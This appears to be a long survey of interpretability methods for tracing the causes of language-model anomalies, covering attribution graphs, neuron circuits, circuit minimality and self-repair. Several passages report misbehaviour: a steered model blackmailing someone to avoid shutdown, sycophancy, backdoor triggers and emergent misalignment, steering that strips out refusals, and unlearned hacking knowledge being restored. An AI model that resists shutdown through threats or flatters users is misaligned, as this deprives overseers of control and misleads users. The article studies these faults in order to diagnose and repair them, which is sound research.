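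An error term has no incoming edges, so researchers can't trace the circuit back past it. In an example from Ameisen and colleagues, a model refused a request, written in scrambled spelling and capitals, for password-stealing software. Nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error terms, and the researchers couldn't trace what had triggered the refusal. Transcoders are probably less accurate on text unlike their training data. That is a serious problem for anyone investigating anomalies, because many of them come from unusual prompts.

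Attribution graphs also omit inactive features, even when their inactivity explains the behaviour. In Haiku, features for familiar people normally suppress "can't answer" features. If the model invents facts about someone, an investigator needs to know why the "can't answer" features were inactive, but the graph doesn't show them. Ameisen and colleagues found these features by comparing prompts about Michael Jordan with prompts about the fictional Michael Batkin.

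Cross-layer transcoders may also skip steps that the original model takes. *Cross-Layer Transcoders Are Incentivized to Learn Unfaithful Circuits* demonstrates this in a tiny model with a known two-step circuit. The model's first layer checks whether inputs $a$ and $b$ differ and whether $c$ and $d$ differ, and its second layer checks whether both are true. A cross-layer transcoder reproduced every output perfectly without using any second-layer features, having learned a lookup table that mapped the inputs directly to the answer.

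The training penalty encourages such shortcuts, because letting an active early feature write to more layers adds less to the penalty than activating another feature later. Gemma 2 2B, a real model, shows signs of the same tendency. Nearly all the influence in its cross-layer graphs came from the first two layers, while in graphs from transcoders trained to imitate one layer each it was spread fairly evenly. A cross-layer graph may therefore omit an intermediate step that the model took.

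One of the main attractions of cross-layer transcoders is that they produce shorter graphs, which are easier to read. For an analogy about capital cities, Ameisen and colleagues report an average path length of 2.3 steps with a cross-layer transcoder and 3.7 with single-layer ones. However, the shorter graph may leave out some steps that the model actually takes.

### Why a head attends where it does

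Because attention patterns are held fixed, the graph also leaves out why an attention head attended to a particular position. It shows only what information the head moved from there. For example, Haiku was asked whether the Second World War ended in (A) 1776, (B) 1945 or (C) 1865, and correctly answered B. The graph traced this answer to the letter B in the prompt, but didn't show why the model chose that option.

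Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, extended the method to cover this. A head's attention score depends on the residual stream at the current (query) position, $x_q$, and at the other (key) position, $x_k$. If we write each as a sum of features, the score becomes a sum over pairs:

$$x_q^{\top} W x_k \approx \sum_i \sum_j a_i\,b_j\,(d_i^{\top} W d_j)$$

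Here $W$ combines the head's query and key weights, $a_i$ and $b_j$ are feature activations at the two positions, and $d_i$ and $d_j$ are the features' directions. Each term is the amount by which one pair of features raised or lowered the score. The approximation leaves out bias terms and reconstruction error.

In the question about the war, a "correct answer" feature was active on option B, 1945. It raised the attention score by interacting with query features for answering a multiple-choice question. Suppressing it on option B and adding it to the other options changed the model's answer, which confirmed the feature's role.

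The formula explains raw scores, but the final attention weights also depend on the scores at competing positions. Researchers still have to look for important suppressive effects by hand.

### Harm pressure, from anomaly to tested repair

Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) used this method to investigate a fault in Haiku. If a user stated a harmful intention before asking a multiple-choice question, the model often gave a wrong answer instead of refusing. The researchers call this "harm pressure" and present their results as preliminary.

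They assembled 129 two-option questions and paired each with a statement of harmful intent. Haiku answered all of them correctly without the statements, but only 48.1% with them. Guessing would score about 50%, while a model that consistently withheld the correct answer would score close to zero.

In the harmful context, the model still usually represented the correct option as correct. Its "correct answer" feature was weaker overall, but it was still more active on the correct option in about 93% of cases. The attention heads, however, often attended to the wrong option, so something was interfering with attention itself, rather than a later layer reversing a correct choice made by the heads.

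When the researchers broke down the attention scores, one query-side feature stood out. In ordinary text it was active where an assistant detected harm in a request and offered an alternative, so they named it "refuse and redirect". They expected it to counteract the "correct answer" feature, but the two barely interacted. Instead, it reduced attention to positions where "harm detection" features were active. This interaction was 3.4 standard deviations below the average for 1,000 random feature pairs. The correct answer still attracted attention as usual, but the reduced attention to harm worked against it, and the two options often ended up with similar scores.

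The researchers then suppressed the refuse-and-redirect feature, and accuracy rose to 93%. Suppressing it only in the queries of certain middle-layer attention heads had the same effect. This is strong evidence that the feature acts through attention.

The evidence for the harm-detection features was weaker. Suppressing the identified feature on the correct option should also have restored the right answer, but it didn't do so consistently. Adding it to the incorrect option raised accuracy to 81%, although the researchers had to intervene in more layers, starting at an earlier one. Several harm-related features may act together, so that suppressing one is not enough. Reconstruction errors also interacted with the refusal feature in ways the researchers haven't fully explained.

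The investigation did not trace the mechanism back to the training data. The base model, which had not yet been trained to act as an assistant, still scored 100% when the questions included harmful intent. Later training may have created the mechanism or extended an existing one to new situations. The 93% result is also only a partial repair. Suppressing the feature everywhere might weaken refusals that the developers want to keep, since Anthropic found signs of similar mechanisms when the model redirected people with medical symptoms to a doctor, or offered a legitimate invoice template to someone who wanted a fake one.

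### Why similar features can have different effects

Finding the refuse-and-redirect feature meant distinguishing it from other refusal features, and feature labels are often too vague for this. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) describes two features that were active when a model named the colour of grass. Both responded to text about green, promoted "green" tokens and came from similar middle layers. Suppressing one changed the answer from "Green" to "Red", while suppressing the other left it unchanged.

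They differed in which later features they influenced. A simple measure of this is the virtual weight $V_{st}$, which compares the source feature's output direction with the target feature's input direction. With millions of features, however, many pairs have large virtual weights by accident, even if they are never active together. Ameisen and colleagues therefore multiply the weight by a term based on how often and how strongly the two are active together:

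$$\mathrm{TWERA}_{st} = \frac{\mathbb{E}[a_s a_t]}{\mathbb{E}[a_t]}\,V_{st}$$

The fraction is the source's average activation, giving more weight to text where the target is strongly active. It is zero if the two never occur together. (TWERA stands for target-weighted expected residual attribution.)

By this measure, feature B was connected to features for colour names in several languages, including a "say green" feature. Feature A was mainly connected to features for the six-character hexadecimal colour codes used in web design. To test this, the researchers asked the model for green's code while suppressing feature A. The answer changed from 00FF00 to 0000FF, which is blue.

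They then collected ten groups of three to five similar-looking features. In each group, only one feature changed the model's answer to a particular prompt when it was suppressed. Claude Opus 4.7 ranked the features in each group by how likely they were to be that one. A normalised rank of 0 means it always put the right feature first, and random ordering would average 0.5.

| Information about each feature | Normalised rank |
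|---|---|
| Text that activates it most | 0.457 |
| The same, plus the tokens it promotes | 0.446 |
| Activating text, plus downstream features | 0.381 |
| All three | 0.355 |

The usual descriptions were barely better than chance. Downstream connections helped, but with a score of 0.355 in a group of five, the right feature still ranks between second and third on average. Ten groups is also a small sample. An investigator can use the connections to decide which feature to test first, but still has to run the test.

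Anthropic also tried the approach on several "desperation" features in Claude Haiku 4.5, using a fictional scenario in which the model could blackmail someone to avoid being shut down. The model normally refused. Amplifying one feature made it blackmail the person, while amplifying the others had no effect. The feature that led to blackmail had downstream connections related to acting on desperation, while the others' connections related only to discussing it.

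### Circuits made of neurons

Cross-layer transcoders take a lot of compute to train, and their errors hide part of the computation. Arora and colleagues, at Transluce and Stanford, avoid both problems by using the model's own neurons as nodes. They rank neurons with RelP, then use it again to estimate how strongly each neuron affects another. They block gradients through the MLP blocks in between so that the estimate includes only direct effects. On subject–verb agreement, the chosen connections reproduced more than 80% of the behaviour, but there were about 100,000 of them, far too many to read, even though the circuit had few neurons.

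The researchers also gave the Dallas question to Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. Their method selected 257 neurons, and they picked out 23 with especially meaningful descriptions. These fell into six groups that matched those in Haiku: "capital", "state", "Dallas", "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin". Scaling the activations of any group except "state" changed the model's top answer in the expected way. For example, suppressing the "Texas" group made the model name capitals of other states.

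Adjusting the activation of a single neuron from the "say a capital" group made the model answer with the state instead of its capital on most of 50 similar questions.

The same two-step structure appeared with a different model and different nodes, so the transcoder is less likely to have created it. But the researchers chose the 23 neurons by hand, partly because their descriptions made sense, and left the other 234 out of the simplified circuit.

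### A separate circuit for each prompt

*Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Rohr and colleagues, 2026) describes ACC++, a method for tracing a circuit when an incident supplies only one prompt. It needs no transcoder or comparison prompt. ACC++ works backwards from the components that directly promote the answer. For each attention head it reaches, it looks for the earlier outputs that made the head attend where it did.

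It does this by splitting the head's combined query and key weights into pairs of directions, using a standard technique called singular value decomposition:

$$x_d^{\top}\,\Omega\,x_s = \sum_k (x_d^{\top} u_k)\,\sigma_k\,(v_k^{\top} x_s)$$

The left side is the attention score between the current position $d$ and the position $s$ that the head attends to. Each $u_k$ is a direction that the head reads at $d$, $v_k$ is the matching direction at $s$, and $\sigma_k$ is the strength of the pair. A candidate signal is one earlier component's output along one of these directions. ACC++ ranks the candidates by their estimated effect on the attention weight, then removes them in order, starting with the largest effect, until the weight falls below a threshold. The removed signals become the circuit's edges, and ACC++ repeats the process for the heads that sent them.

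Franco and colleagues tested this on sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave the bottle to", which the model should complete with "Mary". In Gemma 2 2B, an earlier version of the method produced circuits averaging 688 nodes and 7,086 edges. ACC++ reduced those averages to 87 and 215.

The researchers also had a language model write a short description of each signal, and another model judge whether it matched the text that activated the signal. By this measure, 63% of signals were interpretable in GPT-2 small, but only 31% in the much larger Gemma 2 2B. ACC++ also doesn't trace what made an MLP block send a signal. The original attribution graphs had almost the opposite limitation, since they followed influences through MLP blocks but took attention as given.

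Comparing circuits across prompts showed that the same component can perform the same function in response to different signals. In GPT-2 small, the circuits fell into two clusters, depending on whether the correct name came first or second in the opening pair of names. One attention head moved the correct name to the output in both clusters. When the correct name came second, the head responded to a signal from earlier heads that marked the name as the second item in a pair. When it came first, the head used more general cues about repetition and sentence structure.

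The circuits in Pythia-160M, another small model, varied more with the wording of the sentence. A multilingual model used many of the same components in English, Spanish, French and Portuguese, but some of the signals between them were specific to one language. So a repair that blocks a signal found on one prompt may fail when a user rephrases or translates that prompt. Disabling the shared head would work on more versions of the prompt, but would also interfere with everything else that head does.

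## Is there always a compact cause to find?

Every output of a language model has a complete causal history. The software multiplies and adds numbers, and a record of every step would show exactly how it produced a reply. For a model with 8 billion parameters, that record would contain roughly 8 billion multiplications per token, too many for anyone to use. A circuit is meant to be a short description that names a few parts of the model and predicts what will happen if someone changes them. Whether an output has such a description is an empirical question, and some anomalies may not have one.

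### Why superposition would spread a cause out

The main reason for doubt is superposition, the idea that a model represents more features than its activation vectors have dimensions. Elhage and colleagues studied it in *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), published in Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread, by training small networks on artificial data. A minimal version has three features and only two neurons, with the features' directions 120° apart:

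$$d_1 = (1,\ 0), \qquad d_2 = (-0.5,\ 0.87), \qquad d_3 = (-0.5,\ -0.87)$$

If only feature 1 is active, with a strength of 1, the activation vector is (1, 0). Its dot products with the three directions are 1, −0.5 and −0.5. A network that sets negative values to zero therefore recovers the correct strengths: 1, 0 and 0. If features 1 and 2 are both active with a strength of 1, the vector is (0.5, 0.87) and the network reads each as 0.5, half its true strength. This error is called interference. It matters little if the features are sparse, meaning that each is rarely active. If each is active on 1% of inputs, independently of the others, two or more are active together on only about 0.03%.

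The first neuron in this example contributes to all three features, so disabling it would damage all three. In a large model, a single feature that causes misbehaviour could appear as a pattern across many neurons, each of which also contributes to other features. The cause might still have a compact description in terms of features, which is why researchers train sparse autoencoders.

Polysemantic neurons respond to several unrelated things. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* describes three ways they can arise without superposition, although researchers often treat them as evidence of it. In the simplest, the features are at right angles to one another but don't line up with the neurons. For example, if two features point along (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71), both neurons respond to both features. There are no more features than neurons, and rotating the axes separates the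 features perfectly.

### The case for reading neurons directly

Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026) that researchers had abandoned neurons because they misread the early evidence. Some of that evidence came from Cammarata's own work with Chris Olah. In 2019 they found a car feature in InceptionV1, an image-recognition network, that seemed to spread into a set of unrelated dog neurons. They assumed that later neurons recovered the car from this combination, but Cammarata now reports that none do.

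The last layer of InceptionV1 was also full of neurons that nobody could interpret, which Cammarata attributes to the network's architecture. After architectural improvements, with the same model size and training data, 99% to 100% of the neurons in that layer were easy to interpret. Cammarata also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. Neurons in the small versions represented broader concepts, rather than the mixtures of unrelated concepts that superposition would suggest. For example, a small network had one neuron for many kinds of car where a larger network had several.

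For language models, the argument relies on the way a neuron affects the residual stream. Each neuron adds a fixed vector, multiplied by its activation:

$$\mathrm{MLP}(h) = \sum_i a_i\,w_i$$

Here $a_i$ is the activation of neuron $i$ and $w_i$ is its output vector. A negative activation adds the vector in reverse, so the two signs, or "poles", of a neuron can have different jobs. In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of poles had one main job, about 7% had two related ones, and 2% to 4% remained unexplained. Some apparent mixtures had developed in small steps. For example, one neuron that detected "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Cammarata warns that the 90% figure depends on how many weak activations one counts and what one considers a single job.

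*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), Goodfire's technical follow-up, tests whether descriptions of neurons can predict their behaviour. It studies Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token to a few of its many small MLP blocks, called experts. Setting the weakest 92.2% of the expert neurons' activations to zero raised the model's loss by only 2.9%. A judge model given a written description of a neuron could distinguish text that activated the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. Most neurons had a single dominant function, though some were polysemantic.

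Shone and Dunlap (2026), two researchers at Anthropic, reached a similar view in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* by examining what neurons output rather than what activates them. They describe a neuron in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct that is active for both John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and John, the author of the fourth Gospel. The inputs have little in common, but the neuron promotes the token "John" in both cases. In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

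### Readable neurons may still be too numerous

Even if every neuron had a clear meaning, an explanation that needed 100,000 of them would not be compact. The authors of a reply to Cammarata, inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, tested 23 open models with between 270 million and 35 billion parameters. They measured how many neurons each model had to keep on each token for its loss to rise by no more than 2.9%. Larger models in a family needed a smaller share of their neurons but a larger number:

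| Family | Sizes (parameters) | Neurons needed per token |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270M to 27B | 14,000 to 286,000 |
| Qwen3 | 0.6B to 14B | 31,000 to 187,000 |
| OLMo | 1B to 7B | 45,000 to 105,000 |
| Granite | 2B to 8B | 121,000 to 170,000 |

They also question how far results from mixture-of-experts models apply to other models. An expert's neurons may seem selective because the model sends that expert only certain kinds of token. They found that this sorting explained much of the apparent selectivity in two such models, but they haven't yet run the check on the model that Tigges and colleagues studied.

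These counts cover everything a model needs to predict the next token, including grammar, topic and format. An investigator usually asks a narrower question, such as why the model wrote one word instead of another. Arora and colleagues needed about 200 neurons for subject–verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B, which is a fairer guide to the size of such an explanation, at least for a simple grammatical choice. Anthropic's interpretability team has also become less focused on complete decompositions. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) lists finding the root causes of unwanted behaviour among the team's current aims.

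Shone and Dunlap's results on factual recall are less encouraging. They usually had to change many neurons before a model got a fact wrong. These neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact, so a person could make sense of them, but the model didn't store the fact in any single place.

Linda Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, takes a position between the two camps. She expects something like superposition in the residual stream but not in the neurons. One reason is that the stream has much more to compress, since in Llama 3.1 8B about 460,000 neurons write to only 4,096 dimensions. Another is that superposition everywhere would create too much interference for the model to compute reliably.

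If Linsefors is right, an investigator could read individual neurons but would still have trouble with the connections between them. Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) explain in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* that even perfectly clean features have to communicate through the crowded stream, so some pairs appear to have strong connections that are useless or even harmful to the model. The three, also at Anthropic, still regard neurons as polysemantic, so the company's researchers don't all agree.

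Directions in activation space may not be a reliable unit either. In *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, John Hewitt (2026) trained one steering vector that made a model perform four different tasks, depending on the strength at which he added it. He also found two vectors that each steered the model towards their own task, but whose sum steered it towards an unrelated one. Hewitt trained these vectors to behave this way, so they don't prove that the directions models learn for themselves are equally changeable.

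### Consistent circuits and specific circuits

A small circuit is little help with a repair if it changes from prompt to prompt, or if unrelated tasks depend on it too. Li and Subramani tested for both problems in five models with roughly 2 to 4 billion parameters: two versions each of Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B, plus Qwen3 4B. They used six tasks:

- addition
- Boolean logic
- working out which of two people received something
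- multiple-choice questions about colours mentioned in the prompt
- easy science questions
- harder science questions

For each task they took 1,000 examples and found a separate circuit for each one. They ranked the model's parts with EAP-IG, then again with RelP, and kept the top 10% each time. In one version of the experiment the parts were attention heads and whole MLP blocks, and in the other they were individual neurons. The task's circuit, $S$, contained every part that appeared in at least half of the example circuits. Consistency is the average share of an example's circuit, $C_i$, that belongs to the task's circuit:

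$$\text{Reuse} = \frac{1}{1000}\sum_{i=1}^{1000} \frac{|S \cap C_i|}{|C_i|}$$

To measure specificity on a task, they set the activations of that task's circuit to zero and recorded how much accuracy fell on 200 new examples. They then repeated the test on the same task with the circuits of the other five tasks. The specificity gap is the first loss minus the average of the other five. In an invented example, if disabling the addition circuit lowered accuracy on addition by 60 percentage points and disabling the others lowered it by 55 on average, the gap would be 5 points.

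| Parts of the circuit | Median reuse, EAP-IG | Median reuse, RelP | Specificity gap, EAP-IG | Specificity gap, RelP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heads and MLP blocks | 88.6% | 78.4% | 0.7 points | 5.4 points |
| Neurons | 3.9% | 4.5% | 29.4 points | 26.8 points |

Circuits made of attention heads and MLP blocks recurred across examples, but disabling a task's own circuit harmed that task barely more than disabling another task's circuit. Disabling a circuit made of neurons harmed its own task far more than other tasks, but most of the neurons in these circuits changed from example to example.

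The first result is partly due to size. Gemma 2 2B has 234 heads and MLP blocks, so the top 10% is about 23. Under EAP-IG, the circuits of the two Gemma models consisted almost entirely of MLP blocks, and Gemma 2 2B has only 26 of these, so any two tasks were bound to share most of their circuit. In Llama 3.2 3B, all six tasks shared 17 components (14 MLP blocks and three attention heads). One head attended mostly to the marker at the start of the text, and the other two attended to whichever tokens were relevant to the task. The model seems to need these 17 components for almost everything.

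For most tasks, disabling the components unique to the task's circuit damaged performance on other tasks at least as much as on that task, so those components weren't task-specific. The exception was addition, where disabling them removed 95% of the model's accuracy on addition and 25% on the other tasks. The models apparently have some components that they use mainly for arithmetic.

The low reuse of neurons also doesn't rule out a shared core. The top 10% of neurons in these models is at least 23,000, many of which probably contribute very little. At 3.9% reuse, roughly a thousand neurons in a typical example's circuit also belonged to the task's circuit, and disabling the task's circuit substantially reduced accuracy on most tasks. An investigator could look for that recurring core by tracing many versions of the same prompt. But the core isn't always important, since disabling the neuron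 circuit had no effect on accuracy on the task about who received something.

Li and Subramani tested whether features combine the advantages of both units, using sparse autoencoder features in Gemma 2 2B. The feature circuits were only slightly more consistent than neuron circuits and about as specific, with a gap of 28.3% of the original accuracy compared with 29.7% for neurons.

For circuits made of heads and MLP blocks, changing the attribution method changed the circuit more than changing the task did. Li and Subramani measured the overlap between two circuits by dividing the number of parts they shared by the number that appeared in either. EAP-IG and RelP circuits for the same task had an overlap of only 0.23 on average, while EAP-IG circuits for two different tasks had an overlap of 0.56. For neurons, the overlap between the two methods was 0.16.

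### Several circuits can explain the same behaviour

Two different circuits for one behaviour don't necessarily mean that a method has made a mistake, because both may reproduce it perfectly. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, demonstrate this with a tiny network of logic gates. It has two inputs, $x_1$ and $x_2$, each either 0 or 1, and six gates:

| Gate | $v_1$ | $v_2$ | $v_3$ | $v_4$ | $v_5$ | $v_6$ |
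|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value | $x_2$ | $x_1$ | $x_1$ | $x_1 \oplus x_2$ | $x_1 \oplus x_2$ | 0 |

The symbol $\oplus$ means XOR, which gives 1 if an odd number of its inputs are 1. Two identical values therefore cancel out. The network combines all six gates with XOR, so $v_2$ cancels $v_3$, $v_4$ cancels $v_5$, and the output always equals $x_2$.

One explanation is that $v_1$ copies $x_2$ to the output. But $v_2$ and $v_4$ also produce the right answer without $v_1$. Both contain $x_1$, which cancels when XOR combines them, leaving only the $x_2$ from $v_4$.

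On this account, the network mixes the two inputs and then removes $x_1$. The two circuits share no gates and describe different calculations, yet both match the network on every input. Of the 64 possible subsets of gates, 16 match it this way.

Testing for necessity doesn't settle which is right. Setting $v_1$ to zero in the full network makes the output 0 for every input, and so does setting both $v_2$ and $v_4$ to zero. Someone who disabled the gates one at a time would conclude that five of the six were necessary, although $v_1$ alone is sufficient.

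We might hope to choose the simplest circuit, but "minimal" can mean several things. Hadad and colleagues distinguish four standards:

| Standard | Requirement for a faithful circuit | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Quasi-minimal | Removing at least one particular part breaks it | $v_1, v_2, v_3, v_4, v_5$ |
| Locally minimal | Removing any single part breaks it | $v_1, v_2, v_3$ |
| Subset-minimal | Removing any part or group of parts breaks it | $v_2, v_4$ |
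| Cardinally minimal | No faithful circuit has fewer parts | $v_1$ |

The third circuit in the table passes a strict test because nothing in it is superfluous, but it is still twice the size of the smallest circuit, $v_1$. Being the smallest does not make $v_1$ the true explanation, because all of the first five gates affect the output in the full network.

The same ambiguity can affect the interpretation of a circuit. Several algorithms may fit one circuit, and one algorithm may match several parts of a network's activations equally well, even under intervention. This matters more for predicting what the model will do on other inputs than for only changing its behaviour on the inputs tested.

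The circuit researchers find can also depend on the examples they use. *Certified Circuits* (2026) cites evidence that EAP-IG finds markedly different circuits when researchers paraphrase the prompts that define a behaviour. Some of that variation may reflect real differences in how the model handles each wording, and some may be noise in the method. An audit trail should therefore record whether a circuit persists when the examples or the attribution method change.

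### Finding the smallest circuit can be intractable

A researcher can find a quasi-minimal circuit quickly by binary search. They put the model's parts in a list and test whether the first half is faithful on its own. If it is, they try fewer parts from the start of the list, and if it isn't, they try more. The full list is faithful and the empty list presumably isn't, so the search must reach a point where adding one more part makes the circuit faithful. For the 234 heads and MLP blocks of Gemma 2 2B, this takes about eight checks. The resulting circuit may still contain many parts it doesn't need.

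To find a locally minimal circuit, the researcher tries removing each part in turn and starts again after any successful removal. The number of checks can grow with the square of the number of parts, so Gemma 2 2B, with 234 parts, could need about 55,000. Guaranteeing the smallest circuit by brute force could mean checking every subset of those parts, and there are about 3 × 10⁷⁰ subsets.

Better algorithms can't always avoid this explosion. *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, 2025) analyses many versions of the problem for multilayer perceptrons, which are simpler than transformers. Many of these versions are intractable, meaning that computer scientists expect no algorithm to solve every case in a reasonable time. Accepting an approximate answer often doesn't help.

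These results concern the worst case, and trained language models may be easier to analyse than the hardest possible networks. Methods such as EAP-IG find small circuits in practice. But they can't guarantee that a circuit they find is the smallest possible, or that no compact circuit exists when they fail to find one. Hadad and colleagues obtain stronger guarantees with software that proves properties of neural networks over whole ranges of inputs, but they demonstrated it on image models.

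### Which anomalies are likely to have a local cause?

Faults introduced by narrow training late in a model's development are the best candidates for having a compact cause. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, looked for the neurons behind hidden triggers, emergent misalignment and other faults that several models had acquired through retraining. They compared each neuron in the retrained models with the same neuron in the original. They conclude that such training reuses functions that neurons already had, so a new fault may depend on changes to existing parts rather than on a new mechanism.

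Some attempts to make models forget dangerous knowledge have a very local effect. *Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘* (2026), from the Chinese outlet 新智元, reports that in several models that had supposedly forgotten facts about hacking, restoring a few dozen of about 460,000 neurons was enough to bring back some of the suppressed answers. But Shone and Dunlap had the original model for comparison and knew what the training was for. An investigator with neither advantage might miss an equally small cause.

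Some other faults, such as emergent misalignment (ten controlling features) and harm pressure (one refusal feature), seem fairly compact when described in features. Each may still involve many neurons, because a single feature can.

Wrong facts and failures of general skills are more likely to have distributed causes. Shone and Dunlap's work on factual recall suggests that a model can reach the same fact by several paths, and Li and Subramani found that science questions depend heavily on components that other tasks also use. Their result for addition suggests that arithmetic may be easier to isolate. But these findings are about how models succeed, and a particular error could still come from one faulty step.

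Other anomalies probably have no compact cause at any level. When two tokens are almost tied, many small contributions can jointly determine which one the model produces. The complete history would still account for that token, but a short list of components probably could not predict it.

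## Does changing the behaviour prove that the cause was found?

Suppose an investigator subtracts a vector from a model's activations and the model stops refusing harmful requests. This shows that the vector can control refusal, but not that the model normally uses it to refuse. The model may normally refuse through some other mechanism, in which case a repair aimed at the vector would miss the cause.

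A tiny network from Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, shows how the inference can fail. It takes a number $x$, computes three hidden values and combines them:

$$h = (x,\ 0,\ x), \qquad y = 0 \cdot h_1 + 2 \cdot h_2 + 1 \cdot h_3 = x$$

The output normally equals the input. If the input is 1 and someone sets $h_2$ to 2, the output changes from 1 to 5, so $h_2$ can control the output. But without that intervention, $h_2$ is zero for every input and contributes nothing, so the input affects the output only through $h_3$.

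*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) applies the same distinction to steering. It calls a vector that reliably changes behaviour a "control handle". To claim that the model itself uses the vector, a researcher needs further evidence, for example that the vector works on other kinds of text and affects only the concept in question.

### The circuits before and after a trait vector

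Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu (2026), in *From Trait Vectors to Circuits*, looked for such evidence in Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. They studied refusal and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Each behaviour's trait vector is the difference between the model's average activations on two sets of examples, which are harmful and harmless prompts for refusal, and the same questions with instructions to be sycophantic or not for sycophancy.

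The coordinate $z = v \cdot h$ is the projection of the residual stream $h$ at one token onto $v$, the trait vector scaled to length 1. The researchers split the model at the layer where they measure $z$ and use EAP-IG to find a circuit on each side. The earlier edges that produce the coordinate form the reconstruction circuit, and the later edges that carry the effect of steering to the model's words form the transmission circuit. An ordinary steering experiment tests only the later part of the model, so it can't show what normally sets the coordinate.

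A restoration test checks whether the reconstruction circuit affects the behaviour through the coordinate. The researchers ablate the circuit, which should weaken the behaviour, then reset the coordinate to its original value and leave the ablation's other effects in place. If the behaviour returns, the ablation had weakened it mainly by changing the coordinate.

### Refusal: a compact circuit on both sides

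Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu produced the corrupted run by removing the refusal direction at every layer. A connected circuit of 699 of the 260,956 candidate edges was then enough to reconstruct the coordinate at layer 15 with 98.8% faithfulness.

They ran the restoration test on a separate set of edges, the 3,000 with the highest scores, which didn't have to form complete paths from the input. The table gives the log-odds of refusal at the end of the prompt, averaged over 64 harmful prompts not used to find the edges.

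| Condition | Refusal log-odds |
|---|---|
| Unmodified model | 4.943 |
| 3,000 edges ablated | −9.734 |
| Same ablation, coordinate restored | 4.099 |
| Same ablation, whole layer-15 state restored | 4.943 |

Restoring the coordinate recovered (4.099 + 9.734) / (4.943 + 9.734) = 94.2% of the loss. This is strong evidence that ablating these edges affected refusal through the coordinate. However, the ablation used activations from a run with the refusal direction deleted, so we'd expect most of the damage to lie along that direction. The result doesn't show how the model gets from a harmful request to the coordinate, and the researchers don't claim that it does.

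Steering against refusal reduced the refusal rate from 98.4% to 3.1%. When the researchers let the steering act only through the transmission circuit, which had 8,000 edges, the rate was 9.4%. When they ablated the circuit, steering had no effect.

### Sycophancy: easy to steer, harder to explain

Steering also reduced sycophancy, lowering the average score from 80.2 to 38.7 on a scale from 0 to 100. A transmission circuit of only 2,998 edges carried nearly all of the effect. Taken alone, these results might suggest that sycophancy has a compact cause.

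Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu then examined a change produced by instructions rather than steering. They ran each question with the sycophantic instruction and again with the opposite one, and measured how much the model preferred a stored sycophantic answer to a normal one. Next they copied layer-20 activations from the second run into the first. Copying only the trait coordinate removed 29.7% of the difference in preference between the two runs. Copying everything except that coordinate removed 48.5%, and copying the whole state removed 80.8%.

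So the vector is part of the mechanism, but less than a third of the tested change depended on it. The reconstruction circuit was also much less compact. The largest connected one tested for this vector had 14,656 edges and a faithfulness of only 77%. Sycophancy may depend on several directions, although these experiments don't show how many. They also cover only one model, and instructions may produce sycophancy through a different mechanism from the one that makes a model flatter users unprompted.

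### When later layers compensate

Ablating a component can also mislead in the other direction, by leaving a behaviour almost unchanged even though that component normally produces it. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found that when they ablated one attention layer, another layer compensated, an effect researchers now call self-repair.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measure it by comparing the actual fall in a token's logit with the fall that the component's direct contribution would predict:

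$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{direct effect}$$

If a head adds 0.5 to the correct token's logit but ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2, self-repair made up the other 0.3. Researchers found self-repair in several families of models on ordinary text, but the amount varied widely from token to token. Sometimes the later layers overcompensated, so ablating the head improved the prediction.

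The effect can be large enough to hide the main part of a circuit. In GPT-2 small, three attention heads help supply the right name in sentences like the earlier one about Mary and John. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports that ablating all three reduces the logit gap between the names, initially 2.57, by only 0.28, because eight backup heads compensate. Ablating the three heads and their backups together does 1.9 times as much damage as the separate effects would suggest.

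To find backups, Gong and colleagues measure the effect of ablating each remaining head, first with the main heads intact and then with them removed. They rank the heads by how much the effect grows when the main heads are removed. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, this ranking scored 0.941 at identifying the known backups. The best method that examined only the intact model scored 0.665, because an inactive backup looks much like an irrelevant head.

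Not all compensation comes from idle backups. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that many compensating components are counterweights, which already oppose a signal before anyone removes it. They asked four models whether statements were true and identified one or two core neurons in each that carried about half of the answer. They then varied the core's signal, $\lambda$, from its normal value of 1, through 0, to −1, the value for the opposite answer. The contribution of a later component $r$ roughly followed a straight line:

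$$E_r(\lambda) = \mathrm{own}_r + \gamma_r \lambda$$

Suppose $\mathrm{own}_r$ is 1 and $\gamma_r$ is −3 (invented numbers). The component contributes −2 normally and +1 when the core's signal is gone. Its contribution rises only because the signal it was counteracting is gone, although the rise looks like compensation.

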